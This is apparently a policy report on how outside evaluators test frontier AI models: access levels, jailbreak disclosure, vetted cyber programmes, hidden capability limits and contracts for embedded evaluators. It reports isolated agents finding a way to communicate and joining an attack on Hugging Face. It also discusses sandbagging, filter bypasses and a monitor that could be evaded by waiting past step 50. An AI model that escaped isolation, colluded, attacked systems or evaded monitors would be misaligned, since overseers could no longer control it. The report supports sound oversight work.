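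Researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis of the models, he said that assessment was CAISI's job. If Anthropic's account is fair, the department suspended the model over safeguards that its own testers rated highly.

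Both could be right, since safeguards can be very strong and still not strong enough for a model as dangerous as Mythos. CAISI may also have reached its view only after the order. But the quoted judgement is Anthropic's paraphrase of CAISI's view, from a post announcing that the company had resolved its dispute with the government. It therefore deserves less weight than an assessment published by CAISI would.

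Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of Anthropic's computing power, so it stood to lose money from a suspension. It is therefore unlikely that Amazon exaggerated the flaw for commercial gain. Jassy may not have expected his remarks to lead to export controls.

### The repair and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. But the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic hasn't said how much more often. Users had already complained that the first release was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

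When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 and other models could find the same flaws and produce the same exploit demonstration. If the bypass was as minor as Anthropic says, the repair protected the public very little, and its main benefit was to get the controls lifted. The repair was much more useful if the administration is right that the bypass could have reached Mythos-level abilities, because Opus 4.8 lacks them.

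Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was too pessimistic about the specific technique, though the 99% figure doesn't cover every way of rewording it. She was right about the effect on defenders. Anthropic's later description of its safeguards lists fixing simple or already known vulnerabilities among the benign uses that its classifiers are not supposed to block. Moussouris titled a follow-up post "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

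### A private report with public consequences

Amazon did not publish the bypass, and it told the developer first, as coordinated disclosure requires. Users were harmed because Jassy then took the finding to the government, which acted before the flaw was fixed. Fable 5 stayed online after Pliny's public claims. Amazon's report was private, but it came from a company that officials trusted and whose chief executive could reach a cabinet member the same day.

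In the toy model, a finding does harm only through early publication. By that measure Amazon's researchers did no harm, yet every user lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks. On 15 June, while nobody could use the model, Moussouris made the method public in her post because she thought it was harmless.

Whether Jassy was right to escalate depends on how serious the bypass was. If it had given the public the full abilities of Mythos 5, two days would have been a long time to leave it open, and calling the government would have been reasonable. But there was no agreed measure of severity. Anthropic wrote afterwards that developers had no common standard for which jailbreaks to fix first and governments had none for when to act. Officials judged the bypass by what the underlying model could do, a standard that makes almost any bypass of Fable 5 an emergency. Anthropic judged it by what Amazon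 had obtained from the model, which could make a dangerous bypass look minor if its finder had tried it only on easy flaws. Work on a shared severity scale, a new reporting programme and a government clearinghouse followed or was already under way.

The episode may also make developers warier of outside testing, though this is an inference and no developer is known to have said so. If a narrow jailbreak can lead to a worldwide suspension, each additional tester may help a company learn about a flaw but may also cause it to lose the product. A company could respond by admitting fewer testers, or only those who promise to report to it and give it time before they tell anyone else. The closest published warnings are about other reactions. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said that AI companies might become less open with the government, according to Nolan, and security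 experts told Axios that companies might remove abilities that defenders rely on.

Anthropic has instead given outsiders more access so far, at least publicly. It promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, invited security researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5, and in October let METR's team into its offices. But Anthropic made the promise to the government as part of the settlement that brought its models back, so the promise is weak evidence of what a developer would choose freely.

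Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for showing models to the government before release. That gives companies a strong reason to invite official testers early, when a bad finding means a delay instead of a recall. OpenAI accepted such a delay in late June, when it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to Thomas and colleagues. Kessler's warning gives companies no similar reason to welcome researchers who test a model after its release and can share their findings with anyone.

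## Which forms of access reveal flaws without handing over the capability?

A developer that wants outsiders to find flaws has to decide how much of the model to give them. Shevlane (2022) observed in *Structured Access* that a model is both information and a tool. A developer can hand over the information by releasing the weights, or it can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the tool through an interface, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, an early language model. Shevlane compared access through an interface to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

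The alternative is to release some of the information and withhold the rest, but Shevlane thought this works badly for dual-use technology. People usually end up knowing either too little to use it or enough to use it for anything. When Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT, they left out the last piece of code needed to produce text because they worried about offensive output. The chatbot was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it fully. Information is also easy to pass on, and it can't be taken back. With an interface, the developer can watch what people do, shut out those who break the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

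Shevlane expected researchers to need more access than ordinary users do. He suggested that a researcher could send the developer an analysis tool, and the developer would run it on the model and send back the results.

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) draws on a review of published research and interviews with twelve researchers about the access they needed. Ordinary queries were enough for many evaluations at the time, but researchers who studied a model's internal workings needed to inspect and change almost everything. The paper proposes a "research API" with fine-tuning, log-probabilities, old versions that stay available, and related models of different sizes. Each researcher would get the minimum access a project required, and a board independent of the company's own research could decide who got which access. The proposal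 leaves out the model's internals because these were too sensitive and the methods that use them were immature.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues built on this work in January 2026 with a taxonomy for tests of dangerous capabilities. It covers what testers can do to the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

To interpret what they see, testers need information about the training data, the settings and tools of the released product, and the developer's own test results and safeguards. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who published an explanation of a model's odd behaviour that assumed the developer had trained it with human feedback. Evidence later emerged that the developer had not, so the explanation no longer applied.

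More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. Log-probabilities, for example, give a more precise estimate from fewer runs, which helps testers who are short of time. But extra documents help little if testers have no time to read them. And a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, is very hard to find with black-box queries, even with the full training data.

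Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three access levels, each of which includes what the level below it offers.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, written reasoning, a helpful-only version, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations and gradients, custom training objectives, direct access to the filters |
| Information | Topics in the training data, the product's standing instructions, how the filters work, brief assurances about internal tests | Detailed test methods, settings for tools and data access | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
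| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Gradients show how changing each weight would change the model's output. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for larger jumps or when the release decision depends on the result. They read the EU's code of practice as making AL1 the minimum, but acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation. They describe AL1 as offering "minimal time" but list at least 20 business days for it, which is often more than evaluators get in practice.

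A tester with AL1 access can prove that a capability exists but not that it is absent. The tester can also measure how much the filters help by turning them on and off. A careless tester could leave working attacks on an unprotected laptop, and a hostile one could use the unguarded model for a real attack. The main protection is that the model stays on the developer's servers, where staff can monitor its use and cut off access.

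AL1 is riskier than the term "black-box" suggests, because the tester already has the dangerous capability, at least for a few weeks. AL1 also includes the design of the filters. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1's information as minimal, but elsewhere they class filter design as "substantial" information.

AL2 lets testers see what a model could do after further training. Che and colleagues found that such training can bring out abilities that prompts miss. The filters' responses also show testers which harmful requests nearly got through. A tester could leave with training examples that remove refusals, a list of weak points in the filters, and perhaps the model's size. A developer can limit this by keeping the training examples and the altered model on its own servers and by making testers sign confidentiality agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have already given AISI and CAISI several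 versions of their safeguards to test, along with details of the safeguards' design and known weaknesses.

Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" and unlikely to pose significant security risks. But they also warn about leaked bypass strategies, so whether the risk stays low depends on the safeguards that come with the access.

AL3 gives the best evidence about why a model fails a test, such as whether it lacks the ability or is sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than it can). But activations and gradients could help a hostile tester reconstruct parts of the model. Full transcripts of internal tests may also contain hazardous details, such as information about particular pathogens. Developers can redact what isn't central to the results and have testers work on site or through an interface. Charnock and colleagues reported that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box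 access on a closed model.

### What technical safeguards can and cannot stop

Testers can use white-box tools through an interface without receiving the weights. They write the analysis code, perhaps using a mock version of the model, as the organisation OpenMined has proposed. The developer's staff check that the code won't copy anything it shouldn't, run it on the real model and return the results.

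How much the tester could take away depends on what the staff return. If a model has 100 layers that each produce 10,000 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), the activations for a 1,000-token prompt come to a billion numbers. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximate the weights without much difficulty. If the tester only wants to know how well the activations predict whether the model will refuse, the staff can return a single percentage. This is much safer, but a tester who sees only the percentage can't notice anything unexpected in the activations.

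A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that keeps data private even from the people who run the machine. In principle, the developer could load its model and the tester could load secret test questions without either seeing the other's material, so the developer couldn't train the model on the questions. But the results still have to leave the enclave, and they may themselves be dangerous. Charnock and colleagues also note that enclaves require everyone involved to be online at once, and that such privacy tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before companies can rely on them at scale.

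Logs record who connected, which files they opened and what they ran. They discourage misuse and help investigators trace a leak, but only if someone reads them. AISI's staff caught the July attacks because they were watching the traffic. A developer's log wouldn't show a tester photographing a screen or describing a jailbreak to a friend.

Expiring accounts limit how long a forgotten or stolen login remains useful. But a group reportedly got into Claude Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, and when Bloomberg reported this two weeks later, an account set to expire after a 20-day evaluation would still have been working.

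Least privilege means giving each tester only the access the task requires. Under a related practice, separation of duties, one person might fine-tune the model while another studies the filters, so that neither could build a complete attack alone. But some flaws are visible only to someone who sees both parts. Strict separation could have kept CAISI from finding its attack on ChatGPT Agent, for example.

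A tester who learns that a filter misses a certain kind of request will still know this after their account expires, and no technical safeguard can change that. A confidentiality agreement gives the tester a reason to keep quiet, but a breach may be difficult to prove when nothing was copied. The developer can sometimes make that knowledge less useful by retraining the filter after the test, but it can't do the same for knowledge of the model's architecture.

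### Access for vetted groups

Developers also control access by choosing who gets it. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It added about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic chose organisations because an attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It listed safety testers among the groups it hoped to add later.

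In October 2026 Anthropic combined Glasswing with an older scheme that had offered reduced safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. The *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds attacks on systems the user has permission to test. Specialized Access, which existing Glasswing members receive, covers high-risk tests of systems such as power grids and flight operations.

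Anthropic tested the safeguards for these tiers on Claude Opus 5.5, with five attempts at each of ten simulated cyber operations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results. For Specialized Access, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives only the model's success rate without safeguards.

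| Access | Who can apply | Approved users per organisation | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special access | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0 of 50 |
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Up to 75 | 34 of 50 |
| Specialized | Organisations only | Up to 25 | 67.6% |

On this test, Red Team Access gave users essentially the model's full ability. Even with the limits on user numbers, about 5,000 people would have the least restricted access if Glasswing's roughly 200 members each used all 25 places.

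Applicants for Defense Access must verify their identity, describe their security work, use multi-factor login and replace their API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks for background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of experience. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers and can document recent client work. Except for some exempt organisations, everyone in the program must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

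Companies that defend software can meet these criteria more easily than people who study AI models. An independent researcher can't go beyond Defense Access, where safeguards blocked 46 of the 50 attempts. A university can apply for Defense Access, but an academic group that studies attacks without running a red team would probably struggle to qualify for the next tier. Price is another obstacle for small institutions. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for Glasswing participants, after which Mythos Preview would cost $125 per million output tokens. At that price, an evaluation of 50 runs producing ten million tokens each would cost $62,500, excluding input charges.

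Researchers abroad can apparently apply for the lower tiers, since Anthropic accepts passports and national identity cards. Some large foreign institutions already have access. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had joined Glasswing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But foreign researchers can't count on getting Specialized Access, because Anthropic reviews those applications together with the US government, which in June barred all foreign nationals from two Claude models.

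OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organisations. OpenAI later added tiers, and the highest gives access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for security work. It refuses fewer legitimate security requests and can help people look for flaws in software when they don't have the source code. OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that members can request a higher tier if they provide further evidence that they are legitimate defenders.

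An identity check makes a member easier to trace after a leak, but it doesn't show what the member intends to do. It also does little for researchers who want to evaluate the model itself. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber separately to two government bodies, CAISI and AISI, for that purpose.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) had asked how structured access could reach a diverse range of researchers without entrenching existing inequalities. Shevlane anticipated the complaint about companies' power and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also argued that releasing a model openly lets people use it as they like but gives them no say in how others use it. The US government now has a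 say in Anthropic's top tier, but its review does little to help a university that can't get past the lowest tier.

### The dispute over hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Safeguards can still mislead a researcher who has access. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, a document about the model's abilities and safety. One paragraph disclosed that the company would limit the model's help with advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model would still answer these requests, but its answers would be deliberately less effective and the user would not be told. By contrast, Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity and biology were visible.

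Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of requests. But those requests would come mostly from people who work on AI. Someone testing whether Fable 5 could automate AI research might have triggered the limits on nearly every task.

Hidden limits distort a test more than visible ones. In the Defense Access results, safeguards interrupted 46 of 50 attempts and the other four succeeded. A tester who sees the interruptions knows that the model succeeded in every attempt it was allowed to finish. If the safeguards had silently weakened those 46 answers instead, the tester would have recorded an 8% success rate for a model that succeeds about 68% of the time without safeguards. The model's written reasoning might not have revealed the mistake, depending on how the safeguards worked.

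Anthropic said it limited this kind of help to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". Secrecy may have made the restriction harder to evade, because people who can see a block know which requests to reword. But Anthropic had announced in the system card that the limits existed, so a determined developer would know to compare Fable 5's answers with another model's. An honest researcher would have had to make the same extra comparison.

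The criticism came from people who often disagree about AI. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could use its best model for AI research while weakening it for everyone else. Howard's objection would also apply to a visible limit, while Lambert's complaint about losing access in an underhand way was more about the secrecy.

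Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day. It said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and promised to make the limits visible. It also warned that users might see more harmless requests blocked while it improved the filters. Visible limits are still better for researchers, because a tester can count the blocked requests and leave them out of the results. If a developer has a strong reason to hide a limit from the public, it could still tell invited evaluators which answers the limit affected. Charnock and colleagues include a list of safeguards at AL1, but a list alone wouldn't show evaluators which answers to discard.

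### One suspected capability at three levels

Suppose a developer suspects that its new model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. The developer invites an outside team to test the model on a practice network, starting at AL1. The results below are invented.

| Level | Test and result | What the team could take away |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | With safeguards off, the model fails all 50 runs | Records of failed attacks, knowledge of how the filters work, and anything else it obtained from the unguarded model |
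| AL2 | After fine-tuning on 300 solved exercises, the model succeeds in 20 of 50 runs | The 300 exercises, records of 20 successful attacks, and weak points in the filters |
| AL3 | The team examines the original model's activations during the failed runs | Knowledge of the model's internals and filter thresholds, and the activations themselves if the developer returns them |

The AL1 result is mildly reassuring. If the true success rate were 6%, the chance of 50 straight failures would be only about 4.5%, so the true rate is probably below 6%. But this estimate applies only to the prompts and tools the team used.

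The AL2 result shows that a modest amount of training makes the model capable of intrusion. This matters if the developer plans to let customers fine-tune the model or to release its weights. The 300 exercises are also dangerous, because someone could use them to train an open-weight model that the developer can't monitor. The developer still doesn't know whether the training taught the model a new skill or brought out one it already had.

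AL3 may show whether fine-tuning taught the model a skill or brought out one it already had. If the activations suggest that the original model recognised a way to break in but didn't take it, the model may have been sandbagging. Someone might then find a prompt that brings out the skill, so even the ordinary product could be dangerous. If there is no sign that the original model recognised a way in, fine-tuning probably taught it the skill, and the developer could reduce the risk by restricting fine-tuning. Neither reading would be conclusive. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager in 2023 that no method for interpreting a model's internals was yet good enough to support confident claims about safety, and better methods can still miss things.

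The developer can reduce what AL3 exposes by running the analysis itself and returning only a summary. It can do little about the exposure at AL1, because the team can't run the test without the unguarded model.

If the model had succeeded in 15 of the 50 runs at AL1, the developer would already know that the capability was real. It could start strengthening its safeguards without giving anyone the means to make the model more dangerous. Deeper access would show how much worse the problem could get, but that matters less if the developer has already decided to treat the model as dangerous. Deeper access is most justified when the model fails the test and the developer would otherwise release it on the assumption that it was safe.

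## Who decides what an invited evaluator may publish?

In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Both nonprofits had agreed to these terms. What an evaluator may publish depends on its contract with the developer, however much access it gets.

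### The terms that matter

Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly ask for such clauses, but their effect depends on how the contract defines "confidential". Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, and if the contract treats all of it as confidential, the evaluator needs consent for nearly every sentence. The company can then block the whole report without an explicit right to do so.

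Evaluators have their own reasons to be careful. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed", partly to limit the damage a dishonest employee could do. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

A company with an approval right can stop publication, while a right to see a draft is much weaker. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes sending the participating companies a draft one week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 fell in between. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

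The companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* could also withdraw at any point and for any reason. This right is powerful because a company that expects a bad result can leave without requesting any deletions.

Redaction does less harm if readers can see where something is missing, but METR noted redactions in the *Frontier Risk Report* only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that companies removed other interesting details without a note.

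Some contracts let the evaluator publicly contest a redaction without revealing the missing text. Under such a contract, a company may hesitate to make a redaction it can't justify well, since a public dispute would draw attention to it. But readers still have to choose between two opinions about a passage they can't see, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may prefer not to object publicly.

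The bar on serving two companies at once, which Anthropic and OpenAI discussed, could apply to individuals or to whole organisations. If it covered whole organisations, METR could not have had both six people at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, as it did by November. Each of the few qualified nonprofits would depend on a single developer, and none could compare two developers from the inside. A bar on individuals, with a separate team at each company, would remove most of the risk with fewer of these drawbacks, at least for an organisation with enough staff.

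### Three reasons to withhold a passage

A company might remove a passage because it would help attackers, reveal a trade secret, or embarrass the company. If the passage would help attackers exploit a flaw that the company can repair, delaying publication until the repair is done may be enough. A trade secret can stay valuable for years, but an evaluator can often publish a conclusion without revealing it. Embarrassment doesn't justify withholding anything, and embarrassing facts about safety are often the ones the public most needs.

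A single sentence can help people misuse a model, reveal commercial information and embarrass the company. Suppose an evaluator writes that a company's monitoring system reads only the first 50 steps of each agent's work because reading the rest would cost too much. Someone who wanted to misuse an agent would learn to wait until step 51, rivals would learn how the company runs its monitoring, and customers would learn that it had saved money on safety. The company could truthfully cite misuse or competition as a reason for deleting the sentence, even if it mainly wanted to keep the information from customers. A reader who saw only the word "redacted" couldn't tell which concern had mattered most.

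*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is METR and Redwood's report on the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI removed some context from the report about how it had trained and used the main model involved, citing intellectual property. Training methods are trade secrets, but they are also an obvious place to look for the cause of the model's behaviour, and that cause might reflect badly on OpenAI. There is no evidence that OpenAI was hiding an embarrassing fact, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

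AI companies also have more reason than before to call an awkward passage confidential, because an evaluator's finding could now lower a company's share price or help the other side in court. Reuters points out that AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock-market listings. In November, California sued OpenAI over about 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

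### The September pledges and the October talks

Anthropic and OpenAI both began by promising evaluators freedom to publish. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that OpenAI would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Within days OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

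On 18 September, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025.

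This arrangement conflicts with the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The letter also calls for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. By mid-October, more than 200 researchers had signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

Reuters then reported that the private talks appeared to differ from the public pledges. Two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

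Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the firms learned how its models work and built a relationship with the company. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

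Reuters' sources are anonymous and may have had something to gain from describing the negotiation to a reporter. But the companies' replies are consistent with most of what the sources said. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers' reports, and OpenAI described its current position without saying what it had asked for on 5 October.

On 14 October METR published its own proposal, which asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

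### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Reuters describes the three tiers of access that Anthropic is creating. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier, and METR is the only evaluator known to be in the third. In November, OpenAI published separate terms for each of its four assessors, which thezvi quotes at length along with Apollo Research's announcement.

| Evaluator | Access | Duration | Right to publish | Redaction rule |
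|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Not given | Only with Anthropic's approval | Anthropic can withhold approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | Not given | No approval needed | Evaluator can contest redactions publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Not given | No approval needed | Narrow categories only; METR can contest them publicly |
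| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Four months | Two reports | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
| OpenAI, METR | Saved versions and records of one large training run | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Selected models, and OpenAI's alignment tests with their results | Six weeks | No public results on internal-only models | Not given |
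| OpenAI, Goodfire | Model internals during training | Not given | Will publish findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Not given |

Alignment means how far a model behaves as its developer intends. Where the table lists no redaction rule for an OpenAI assessor, OpenAI presumably follows its standard practice of redacting confidential information.

METR has the strongest publication rights of the seven. Anthropic can't veto its findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. Anthropic can ask for redactions of customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can describe the kind of information removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

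None of those three categories covers information that would help an attacker. Both outlets give them as examples, so the contract may contain others. If no category covers such information, METR decides for itself whether a jailbreak or a gap in Anthropic's monitoring is too dangerous to publish. METR has no commercial reason to publish such details, but it would still need to ask Anthropic, which knows better which flaws it has already fixed.

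At the first tier, SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Requiring approval is easier to defend there than anywhere else in the table, because details about pathogens can be dangerous for years. But Anthropic said it required approval of newcomers' reports because they were inexperienced with its models, a reason that would apply equally to a harmless subject. Anthropic also said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review, so SecureBio has to write its assessment knowing that the company will then decide whether to grant them.

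Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The limit on removals is good, but a company that wants to remove an unfavourable finding can usually point to something confidential in it.

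Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that her team skipped a safety test before a launch, and Apollo finds no record either way. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company a say over the kind of evidence most likely to be known to employees but missing from records.

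OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo speaks to. According to Mother Jones, in many cases it also approves each member of the assessors' teams, and it can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. (Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

The scope of an assessment can limit what the public learns even if the company redacts nothing. METR proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models. OpenAI agreed to an assessment of its largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on an agreement about scope. thezvi notes that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety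 commitments.

OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase and says it designed the rules with the assessors' input, to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and independence. Transluce intends to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access. thezvi welcomed the agreements as a first step but thought they fell well short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

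### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni wrote that in his exit call, OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

The three published an open letter urging OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded assessors and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for abandoning it. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said they had worked within the norms of the time and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also said that Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and reported it to an executive.

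OpenAI said an internal investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It also said it agreed with the letter that models need to remain monitorable, was still committed to embedding assessors and was finalising their contracts (quoted in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

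OpenAI has not made its evidence public, so outsiders can't judge who is right. The dismissals could still affect evaluators, because an employee who hears that a colleague lost his job for talking too much to outsiders may answer an assessor's questions more cautiously, even if the colleague did break the rules. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic tries to prevent this by encouraging employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

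When OpenAI announced its November agreements, all three argued that the structure made it easy for the company to hide what it wanted. Balesni recalled that in his last week he watched outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why such talks were necessary after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer. The three saw OpenAI's dealings with evaluators up close, but they have an obvious grievance. Their criticism is easier to trust where the published terms support it, as they do on the choice of interviewees and the narrow scope.

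### The Hugging Face investigation

Two of the dismissed researchers had helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR and Redwood's separate investigation is the best-documented example of evaluators working inside a company on a subject that embarrassed it.

Wijk and colleagues report that they could describe the scope and conditions of their work, and that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR took no payment, as is its policy, but the team accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates and questions. The effectiveness of its safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and the quality of its own investigation were out of scope.

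The researchers were due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. The researchers pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in total. They had to wait until the last visit for a set of 1,196 transcripts that covered nearly all the agents on the main message board. The two sets overlapped, so they had about 1,300 transcripts altogether. They published eleven days after the last visit began.

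The researchers had taken "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned from the late transcripts, on their third visit, that it was an agent's name and usually referred to one that had coordinated hundreds of others. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, they would have misread the messages about one of the main organisers in their report. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the team back, but the terms the researchers describe did not require it to.

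Some of the redactions seem to have taken little away from readers. The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, again citing intellectual property. The researchers included labeled paraphrases of others. Rivals can use a model's raw reasoning to train their own models, but another 70 short excerpts would probably not have helped them much. Readers lost the exact wording, which matters when judging whether an agent knew it was doing something wrong.

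The report includes a statement near the top that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. Readers can learn from such a statement whether the gaps matter without learning what was removed. Its reliability depends on the evaluator's judgement and willingness to complain.

In a footnote, the researchers acknowledge that METR depends on good working relationships with companies. They worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and they say this worry affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI for being forthcoming.

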